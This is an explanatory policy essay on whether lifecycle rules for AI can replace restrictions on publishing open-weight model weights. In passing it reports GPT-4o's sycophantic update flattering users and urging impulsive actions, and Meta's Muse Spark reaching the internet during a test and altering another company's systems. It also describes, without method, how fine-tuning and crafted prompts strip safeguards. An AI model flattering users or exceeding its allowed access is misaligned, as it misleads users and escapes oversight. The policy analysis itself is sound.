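# Whether lifecycle regulation of AI can substitute for restrictions on open-weight model release

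## What release restrictions are meant to achieve, and what lifecycle rules regulate

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to turn an input into an output, so anyone who has them has a working copy of the model. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most developers who publish weights don't release the training code and data. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else sends requests to a hosted service through an app or a programming interface (API).

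Some governments and commentators want to stop or license the publication of the most capable models' weights, which led to an open policy dispute in the United States in 2026. Others answer that lifecycle regulation, meaning rules on training data, fine-tuning, distribution and deployed services, can achieve the same ends while the weights stay public. Whether it can replace a restriction on release depends on what the restriction is meant to achieve and who can act at each stage of a model's life.

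### From training data to a running service

A company that intends to publish a language model (the original developer) begins by collecting trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, much of it from the web. A regulator could require the developer at this stage to remove hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, and to disclose how it did so. Disclosure alone would add information, because developers' documentation often omits how much data they filtered (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

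In pretraining, the model learns to predict this text and acquires most of its core knowledge. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few organisations can afford pretraining, and a regulator can easily identify the one responsible. The regulator could require the developer to report large training runs, test for dangerous abilities during them and guard the weights against theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but a theft would have much the same effect as a release.

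Next the developer trains the model to respond as intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first fine-tunes the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model write answers, scores them against a set of reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of training also produces refusals of dangerous requests, which are a safeguard inside the weights. A regulator could require tests of the finished model, including worst-case evaluation, in which testers modify the model as a capable attacker would. OpenAI ran such a test on its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and reported in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the adversarially fine-tuned version fell short of the company's "High" capability level for biological,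 chemical and cyber risks. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

The developer then uploads the weights to a model repository such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. At this stage, a regulator could demand documentation and an outside audit, and could require the repository to take down models that break its rules. A requirement to test the model and publish the results is a lifecycle rule, but it becomes a release restriction if a failed test bars the developer from releasing the weights.

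After release, modifiers can fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, for example to handle a minority language or draft legal documents. A regulator could require them to repeat the safety tests and, if they change the model enough, to take on the duties of a developer. Deployers put the model into a product, and a regulator could require them to filter content, watch for abuse and report incidents. OpenAI warns businesses that build on gpt-oss that they may need extra safeguards to match the protections of OpenAI's own hosted service. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) spreads responsibility across all these actors because no single one controls an open model.

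Lifecycle rules leave a gap when a person downloads the model and runs it privately for a criminal purpose. This person may legally count as both a modifier and a deployer, but in practice no regulator knows that they exist.

### What publication changes

A hosted service can screen every prompt and answer with classifiers separate from the model. A developer can ship the same classifiers with open weights, but a user who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), still considers these classifiers useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as a starting point for companies that build products.

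Release also makes the safeguards inside the weights removable. Casper and colleagues report thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal laborious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can unintentionally erode safety training. Closed models have related weaknesses, since users can get round refusals with crafted prompts and some developers sell fine-tuning access, but the developer can see this happening and cut the user off.

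Developers who release a model's weights also give up the ability to monitor its use. As Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release*, the operator of an API can identify users, limit their requests and block them, whereas malicious users can run a local copy unobserved. Hardware costs make this somewhat harder with the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, about $200,000 of hardware, even at reduced precision. Users who can't afford that have to rent machines, so a cloud company is still involved. But small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer.

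Finally, nobody can recall copies of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. On the night of Sunday 27 April, prompted by usage data and user feedback, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If the same fault had appeared in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch,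 but it could not have replaced the copies they already had. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access once a determined attacker has the weights.

The faulty GPT-4o update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway, and the problem became clear only in ordinary use. The ability to withdraw a model therefore protects against problems that tests miss, and a developer who publishes weights lacks that protection. Removing a model from repositories still helps. Bengio and colleagues call it a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

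### Forms of release restriction

The options for a government run from outright prohibition to conditions on timing and place. They differ in whom they bind.

- A ban forbids developers to publish the weights of a whole class of models.
- A licence requires an authority's permission before publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, and argues that a licensing regime should include free-speech protections in either case.
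- A capability threshold confines the restriction to models that can do specified dangerous things. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones and would suspend release in the red one. They would place the threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer has so few controls left after release.
- Staged release widens access step by step. For its model GLM-5.3, in August 2026, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered broader access and an API, and published the full weights only after it had completed its safety evaluations. Z.AI chose this course itself; a law could make it compulsory.
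- An export control restricts transfer to foreign countries and people. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts how the US Commerce Department in June 2026 required a licence for any foreign person's access to two closed Anthropic models. Anthropic could not verify nationalities in real time and switched the models off for everyone. For open weights the difficulty is greater still, since an article in Just Security observes that developers would have to check who their users are, which would end open access.
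- Market exclusion keeps a model that somebody has published abroad out of the domestic market. The US government considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which according to SiliconANGLE would in effect have barred American companies from their models without a licence. Such a measure binds domestic users and hosts and leaves the foreign publisher free to publish.

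These forms are easy to combine. For example, a law might require a licence only above a capability threshold, and the licence might prescribe a staged release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, reject the framing of "open" against "closed" altogether, which is reasonable given the range of intermediate options.

### Five goals

Advocates of restriction do not all want the same thing. Their aims come down to five:

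1. Deny dangerous capability to malicious users.
2. Keep safeguards in place, against deliberate removal and also against accidental damage by well-meaning modifiers.
3. Keep use visible, so that somebody can detect abuse, trace it and stop it.
4. Keep the power to patch or withdraw a model when a fault comes to light.
5. Deny capability to rival states.

The first goal covers two kinds of harm that call for different standards. Fraud, blackmail and abusive images are frequent, and each incident does limited damage to society as a whole, though victims may suffer badly. Bengio and colleagues find such misuse well documented, though systematic data on its extent remain scarce. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A partial measure is worth having against such harms, because if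 a rule makes most offenders give up, it prevents most of the harm, and the authorities can learn from the remaining cases.

A biological attack or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure would be rare but could be catastrophic. A measure that deters most would-be attackers lowers this risk, but those it fails to deter are likely to be the most capable, and even one successful attack may be more than a society can accept. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On cyber tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts recent leading open models four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

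It is less certain how many people could exploit a dangerous open model. Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because the largest models need substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune. But they also say that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to download.

Denying capability to rival states is a separate goal from safety. The usual rationale for export controls is that adversaries can use American AI to build up their military and economic power (Cremean, 2026). A rival government may want a model for logistics, software or industrial research, and neither refusal training nor filtering pathogen data would block those uses. Critics writing in Lawfare, among others, dispute the premise that denial keeps the United States ahead. Denial is also in tension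 with international cooperation, whereas *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries share an interest in managing.

### Benefits of openness and the test of substitution

A substitute for restricting open release is worth looking for because open release has considerable benefits. Researchers outside the large companies can inspect an open model's internal workings, check the developer's claims and attempt realistic attacks. The release of DeepSeek R1, for example, allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Businesses and public bodies can adapt a model without paying for pretraining, and can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can fine-tune a model themselves. Cyber defenders can run models on their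 own infrastructure to look for vulnerabilities, and competition from open models weakens the hold of a few large firms and countries. According to SiliconANGLE, even Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which publishes no weights for its main models, has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Lifecycle rules substitute for a release restriction on a given goal if they achieve that goal about as well as an enforceable restriction would. The answer may differ from goal to goal. For the first goal, it may also differ between fraud and biological attack, because "about as well" is a much stricter demand for biological attack. The comparison is with an enforceable restriction because no government can impose a perfect one that keeps dangerous weights out of everyone's hands. An actual restriction binds developers within a government's reach, for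 as long as it stays in force. It achieves little where people can already download an equally capable model, which is why there is an argument over marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose. Where a foreign developer is free to publish and domestic users can still obtain the weights, the restriction may achieve very little, and lifecycle rules need only do about as well.

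## Arguments for replacing release restrictions with lifecycle rules, and the replies

Few people in this dispute ask for a complete ban on open weights. The dispute became public in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Even sceptics rated the open-weight model about level with the best public models of early 2026 (Stout, 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Reports followed that US officials were considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open models, and Nvidia organised an industry letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*).

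Anthropic's chief executive then denied that the company had ever advocated a ban. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, wrote that his main worry was authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States, whether or not they publish the weights. Masnick was unconvinced, and argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that makes open models good. Alexander (2026), in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, surveyed the dispute in August and found nobody who admitted to leading the side in favour of a ban. Some Trump administration officials leaned against open weights because of China but had not explicitly asked for a full ban, and most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral. People do disagree about whether anyone should have the power to stop the release of a particular dangerous model, or whether rules on the other stages of the lifecycle make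 that power unnecessary.

### Regulating use instead of models

Supporters of use-based regulation argue that a model does no harm until somebody uses it, and that the law already forbids most of the harmful things people might do and holds offenders liable whatever tool they used. They conclude that lawmakers should regulate what people do with models and leave development and publication alone. The investment firm a16z, which backs AI start-ups and so has an interest in the outcome, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but there are no separate rules for how companies make hammers.

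*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made the same case in response to a white paper on regulating frontier models. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) added a distinction between release, which means handing the weights to someone else, and deployment, which means running a system that uses them. This makes the argument easier to turn into law, because a law can put duties on deployment without restricting release. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that tests before release are inadequate because a regulator would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not yet exist. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use instead.

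Stout applies the argument to the companies that provide access to models. He calls them the "least-cost avoiders", the parties who can prevent misuse most cheaply, because they can see new accounts, payments and query patterns. His main example is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. The White House said Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model through disguised access. Anthropic has disclosed that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout sees this as a failure of API security that a ban on open weights would not fix.

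The main reply is that rules on services do not cover someone who runs a model privately. Better API security might have slowed Moonshot down, but a criminal who downloads K3 needs no account with Anthropic or anyone else. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) distinguishes three places where people run open models. A dedicated hosting platform knows which models its customers use, so it may be able to arrange some monitoring with the developer. A general cloud company rents out machines and may not know what runs on them. When people run a model on their own hardware, nobody else sees how they use it. Licence conditions don't solve this problem because, as Tech Policy Press observes, they are meaningless to scammers and hostile states that already operate outside the law.

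Criminal law still applies to private users. Police can trace a fraudster through victims and bank transfers without learning which model wrote the messages. The use-based argument is therefore fairly strong for fraud and similar crimes, because offenders leave evidence, punishment deters some of them, and courts can order compensation.

The argument for punishing misuse instead of restricting release is much weaker for a biological attack. Punishment cannot undo a catastrophe and would do little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and no individual could pay for the damage. Comparing a model to a hammer works because one person with a hammer can do only limited harm. Governments control who may make and buy explosives, which can do much more.

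Use-based rules are also not necessarily lighter. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, highlights the argument that regulating only by use or risk sounds friendlier to markets but often gives regulators a far broader scope. A rule on uses can affect every clinic, bank or school that adopts a model, whereas a rule on frontier development affects a handful of companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore proposes regulating large AI developers as organisations, instead of particular models or their uses.

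### Placing responsibility where control lies

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, makes a more developed case for lifecycle rules in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He observes that open weights divide control among several parties. A product builder, for example, decides which data and tools the system can reach and which actions need a person's approval. He also argues that people should answer for the choices they control. He concludes that each party should have duties covering what it controls, and that the law should allow publication by default.

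His example is a coding agent that generates a database command. Whether the command runs depends on the permissions people gave the agent, so they can still prevent the harm after the model produces its output. He compares this with road safety. Manufacturers certify their cars, drivers pass a test, and bars hold licences that they can lose. In many US states, a bar is also liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone.

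This works well when a company builds a product. If a criminal downloads the weights and runs them at home, there is no product builder, and only the criminal is in control. The original developer was the last law-abiding party who could have prevented the harm, when it published the weights. So for models that could do grave harm, Buytaert's own principle seems to lead to a rule on release. The comparison with cars is also limited, because the police can see a drunk driver on the road, but nobody can see a private copy of a model.

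Buytaert accepts much of this. He calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restriction. He would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing models and tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move access to another country or channel. By catastrophic he means mass casualties or comparable systemic harm, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had reached this point, though he expected one eventually would. He therefore wants governments to rely mainly on lifecycle rules but keep the power to block a release in such cases.

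Dividing responsibility is also difficult in practice. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes. Until a law settles this, the developer and the modifier can each claim that the other is responsible.

### Marginal risk and its accumulation

Another argument for lifecycle rules is that most releases add little risk, because people can already do the same things with a search engine, older software or another model. Its supporters conclude that governments should focus on defences and rules on use.

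The framework behind this argument comes from Kapoor and colleagues. They set out six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models, and applied them to sexual images that people make of others without consent:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it. Here they are mostly individuals or online groups who target acquaintances and public figures.
2. Establish how much harm occurs without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and users of one Telegram bot had generated over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
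3. Describe the existing defences, such as the nonprofit Stop NCII, which coordinates removal across platforms.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm. Users can fine-tune them to depict a specific person, after which non-experts can use the result, and there were several documented cases.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so keeping them out of people's hands is generally not feasible, but a crackdown on models tailored for this purpose is.
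6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Better safeguards in future models would not stop people misusing those already released.

They concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case, but they thought the feasible remedy was a lifecycle measure directed at the tailored models and the images. High marginal risk does not by itself show that a release restriction would work.

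Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find and fix flaws first. They also knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

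That was in February 2024, and the assumption is less reliable now that the UK AI Security Institute puts leading open models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. In September 2026 Anthropic argued that Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 poses a major risk of cyberattacks, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so its judgement needs independent confirmation. By contrast, Stout argues that cheap local models may be the only economical way to provide phishing detection and similar protection on billions of devices.

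Kapoor and colleagues also did not show that most releases add little risk. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse, found the analysis incomplete in six, and concluded that research was insufficient to characterise the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. They say their framework leaves out unknown risks and provides no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks.

The larger objection is about the baseline. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline compares a new model with a world without modern AI, for example with the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI used post-AI comparisons for its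 gpt-oss models, measuring them against the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and against closed ones. It explains that OpenAI gave more weight than before to the harm a release would add, because it could do so little afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues warn that increases in risk over successive releases can compound into a substantial total, even if each looks acceptable. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator allows any release that raises the risk at the time by no more than 10%. After ten such releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times its original level (1.1 to the tenth power), though no developer would have broken the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the absolute risk rises without anybody detecting it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*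 (2025) calls it bad risk management to judge open releases against a developer's previous open releases.

GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* adds that a company may misjudge a competitor's model and wrongly conclude that it can relax its own safeguards. If one company lowers its standards, many others may follow at once. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, grow with the number of users even if an equally bad model already exists.

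Both calculations can be right. If everyone can already download an equivalent model, refusing one more release achieves almost nothing, however high the total risk is. So the accumulation argument supports a binding ceiling on total risk for all developers better than it supports refusing one company's release. But restricting the first open model to cross a dangerous threshold could prevent a good deal of harm, at least until another developer releases an equivalent.

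### Displacement into unsupervised settings

Some opponents of restriction argue that it can make things worse. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, begins by noting that most countries cannot train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of these offer the graphics processors that AI requires. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI computing clusters, and China about 15%. Gomes then argues that when governments restrict access, people turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled hardware, where oversight is minimal. He concludes that restriction may reduce visibility without reducing risk in proportion.

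He offers two main pieces of evidence. The US Department of Justice broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

The smuggling case and the survey make displacement plausible but don't measure it, and neither is evidence about restrictions on weights. The smuggling case shows that people evade export controls on chips, but not how many chips the controls kept out. The survey is about staff who ignore their employer's rules on public AI tools.

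The displacement argument is mostly about legitimate users. A hospital that uses an open model through a monitored host becomes less visible if a ban pushes it to an obscure foreign provider, whereas a criminal who switches from one private copy to another was already invisible. For legitimate users, Gomes himself accepts that the effect depends on the alternatives. He expects the worst results from restriction "without governed alternatives", and thinks that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity where auditors can see it.

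Gomes prefers to keep weights open and put controls into the chips that run them. New chips could carry tamper-resistant modules that log large training runs and check in periodically with a licensing authority. This is one of the few proposals that could extend lifecycle rules to private users, but chips already sold would remain outside the system for years. Gomes criticises the EU's AI Act because the modifications that remove safeguards need too little computing power to trigger its duties. But his own first rule would log only training runs above a threshold, so it would have the same weakness unless the threshold were very low.

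### Reviews without the power to refuse

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, Mark MacCarthy (2026) of Georgetown University argues that the government needs some way to restrict access to dangerous open models, though he considers a blanket ban a terrible idea. In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for AI models that apparently leaves out open-weight ones. MacCarthy argues that open models pose the same risks in ordinary use as closed ones. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in holding it to a lower standard for that reason. He also argues that mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government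 can ban models that fail them.

Lifecycle rules can give developers other reasons to act on a review. A regulator could publish the results, fine a developer who ignores them, exclude the model from government contracts or make the developer liable for later harm. These measures may be enough for ordinary harms but probably not for a catastrophe, because the damages could exceed the developer's assets and a foreign developer may never pay.

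A common objection to MacCarthy is that reviewing an open model is pointless when users can remove its safeguards in minutes. He answers that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. This is only partly convincing, because the operator of a closed model can notice the fine-tuning and cut the customer off. A better answer is that reviewers can do a worst-case evaluation of the modified model.

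The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, says people share published weights around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that many countries have banned guns with good results. Most people would look for a banned model on a site like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these are subject to US law. Khawam similarly thinks export controls can still work, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

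MacCarthy's answer is stronger for large models, which need expensive hardware, than for small ones that run on a laptop. It also means that once someone has published the weights, a ban has to be enforced through the same hosts and cloud companies that lifecycle rules would regulate. A ban also lets the government act before publication, but only against developers it has jurisdiction over. MacCarthy concedes that companies and users outside US jurisdiction are the real enforcement problem. He proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage.

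### Waiting for a first warning

Alexander expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run, but he would not campaign for a ban now. He argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly once something has happened. He also expects misuse to worsen gradually, so that the first serious incident will be fairly small. In his view, AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so an early attack might be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expects that the government would then ban everything, and campaigners would not have wasted political capital on a fight they were bound to lose. He does not apply this reasoning to a takeover by superintelligent AI, because the AI would try to give no warning.

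As evidence, he cites Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks, where at least half of the non-state attacks killed nobody. The strongest counterargument, which he raises himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between the small improvement and the enormous one.

This is more serious if attempts are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interval lasts one year and attempts occur at random, on average once every two years. The chance of no attempt in the interval, and so of no warning, is then about 61%. With an average of four attempts a year, it is about 2%. Alexander thinks that AI will make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone will be enough to alarm governments. But a wave of hacking might lead to better cybersecurity rules without reducing biological risks.

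A ban that follows a warning also comes too late to contain models already in circulation, including the one that helped with the first attack. Waiting is therefore reasonable for harms that a society can absorb while it learns from them, but risky for harms that could become catastrophic within one or two generations of models.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the arguments fit together. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse AI, 900 through hosted services and 100 by running models themselves. Rules on services stop 95% of the first group and none of the second. A ban on releasing dangerous models stops 80 of the 100 if no equivalent is available elsewhere, but only 5 if they can download an equally good foreign model.

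| Rules in force | Misusers left on hosted services | Misusers left running their own model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Service rules | 45 | 100 | 145 |
| Service rules and a ban, no foreign equivalent | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Service rules and a ban, foreign equivalent available | 45 | 95 | 140 |

In every row, service rules prevent far more misuse than the ban does. The ban still isn't redundant, because it affects different people, namely misusers who run their own models. Out of 100 such misusers, it stops 80 in one case and 5 in the other.

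The result depends on how many people self-host. If only 20 of the 1,000 self-hosted, service rules alone would leave 69 misusers, and adding an effective ban would reduce this to 53. If 400 self-hosted, service rules alone would leave 430, and adding the ban would reduce this to 110. Service rules may also lead more people to self-host. If a fifth of the 855 people whom the rules stop, or 171 people, downloaded a model instead, service rules alone would leave 316 misusers, and adding an effective ban would reduce this to about 99. Strict service rules can therefore make a release restriction more valuable.

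Safety researchers often recommend several layers of protection, reasoning that an attacker must get past all of them. If two independent checks each miss 20% of attempts, together they miss only 4%. But this benefit applies only to people who must pass through every layer. In the example, another check on hosted services that catches 80% of the remaining 45 people would leave 9, for a total of 109. Adding more checks there could not reduce the total below 100, because 100 people use no hosted service.

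Counting people also leaves out how much harm each can do. Suppose the 20 who get around an effective ban are the most skilled and do 100 units of harm each, while everyone else does one unit. Under service rules alone, the total is 45 + 80 + 2,000 = 2,125 units. The ban removes 80 of these, or about 4%, even though it cuts the number of misusers by more than half. If all 100 self-hosters were equally dangerous, the same ban would remove most of the harm.

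### What argument alone cannot settle

Nobody can work out these quantities from first principles. The number of people who run models privately for harmful purposes is hard to measure because they do it in private. If Tse and colleagues are right that well-resourced actors are the main concern with the largest models, there may be few self-hosters, each able to do a lot of harm. Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear how much more risk open-weight models will pose than closed ones.

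Whether equivalent models are available depends largely on the Chinese government's decisions. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, observes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If that continues, an American ban looks more like the last row of the table. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cautions against assuming that it will. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

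Better data would not settle who should bear the burden of proof. Buytaert wants clear evidence of catastrophic danger before a government blocks a release. Özcan and colleagues would require developers of powerful open models to provide assurances of safety, and they warn that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. When there is no clear evidence that a model is either dangerous or safe, the developer could release it under Buytaert's rule but not under theirs.

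## Proposals that keep a release decision inside lifecycle regulation

Buytaert disagrees with Özcan and colleagues about who must prove what, but both would let somebody refuse a particular release. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 start from that shared position. Under these proposals, publication is one more stage in a model's life, with its own tests and more than one possible outcome. Lifecycle rules and release restrictions then complement each other. Most models would still appear on Hugging Face as they do now, while a few would come out late, go only to approved users or stay unpublished.

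The most detailed proposal is the framework by Tse and colleagues, which Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026. It covers only open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the current frontier. Its warning levels come from a companion framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. A red line is an unacceptable outcome in an area such as cyberattack or biological weapons, and a yellow line is an early sign that a model is heading towards one.

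### How the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework works

Tse and colleagues ask a developer to judge a planned release on four dimensions:

- **Deployment environment** means where people will run the model and who can oversee them. A company that hosts its own model can enforce the same settings everywhere. Anyone can put downloaded weights into a hospital system or a private project, under any country's rules or none.
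- **Threat source** means whoever or whatever could cause the harm. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who copy published jailbreaks, skilled developers with one machine and standard fine-tuning tools, professional engineering teams, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. Faults in the model and human error also belong here.
- **Enabling capability** means what the model can do. For open weights, the relevant measure is what a well-resourced actor could get out of the model by modifying it.
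- **Societal resilience** means how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. It improves, for example, when companies that make DNA to order have to check the sequences that customers request.

The first three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and a model crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what a society's resilience can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and offer no formula. If resilience improves, a model that is too dangerous to publish one year could be acceptable the next with the same weights.

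The framework sets lower thresholds for open weights, partly because the developer keeps few controls after release. An open release also reaches all four groups of users at once, and the developer can't exclude any of them. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted service may therefore exceed the threshold for open release. Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the thresholds should be, but they allow for raising them later if the community around open models gets better at finding and fixing threats.

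The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, it publishes the weights with documentation and does whatever monitoring is possible afterwards. A model qualifies only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including ones that no longer refuse anything. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further measures, and the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release until it has re-evaluated the model.

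A yellow classification already restricts release. For closed models, the usual measures at this level are identity checks, content filters on the API and oversight of deployment, all of which require users to reach the model through the developer. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the model behind an API while the developer evaluates it, giving access to vetted researchers, or allowing downloads only by approved users. Under each option the general public cannot download the weights, at least for the time being, so whether an ordinary user can download them depends on whether the model is classified yellow or green.

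Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes the weights of its leading models and staged the release of GLM-5.3 in a similar way. So companies that sell closed models are not alone in thinking that someone should be able to withhold a model. But the framework leaves this power with the developer, which loses business by using it. The power is also useful only before publication. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses by others, such as hosting platforms and companies that use the model.

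### What evidence should open the weights

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered scheme in which developers would have to provide stronger assurances of safety as their models become more capable. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank where they work, has suggested that the weights of some future models might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

The tiers are meant to keep these conditions from applying to ordinary models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to danger, but a single rule for all ten would be too strict for some or too lax for others. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds a reason for supporters of open weights to accept clear thresholds: one serious misuse could end openness altogether.

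All of these schemes need evaluations that suit open weights, and few developers carry them out. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests were largely designed for closed models and miss the distinct risks of open ones. The paper proposes "proportional evaluation" approaches and checks 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against them. Only one family met approaches PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

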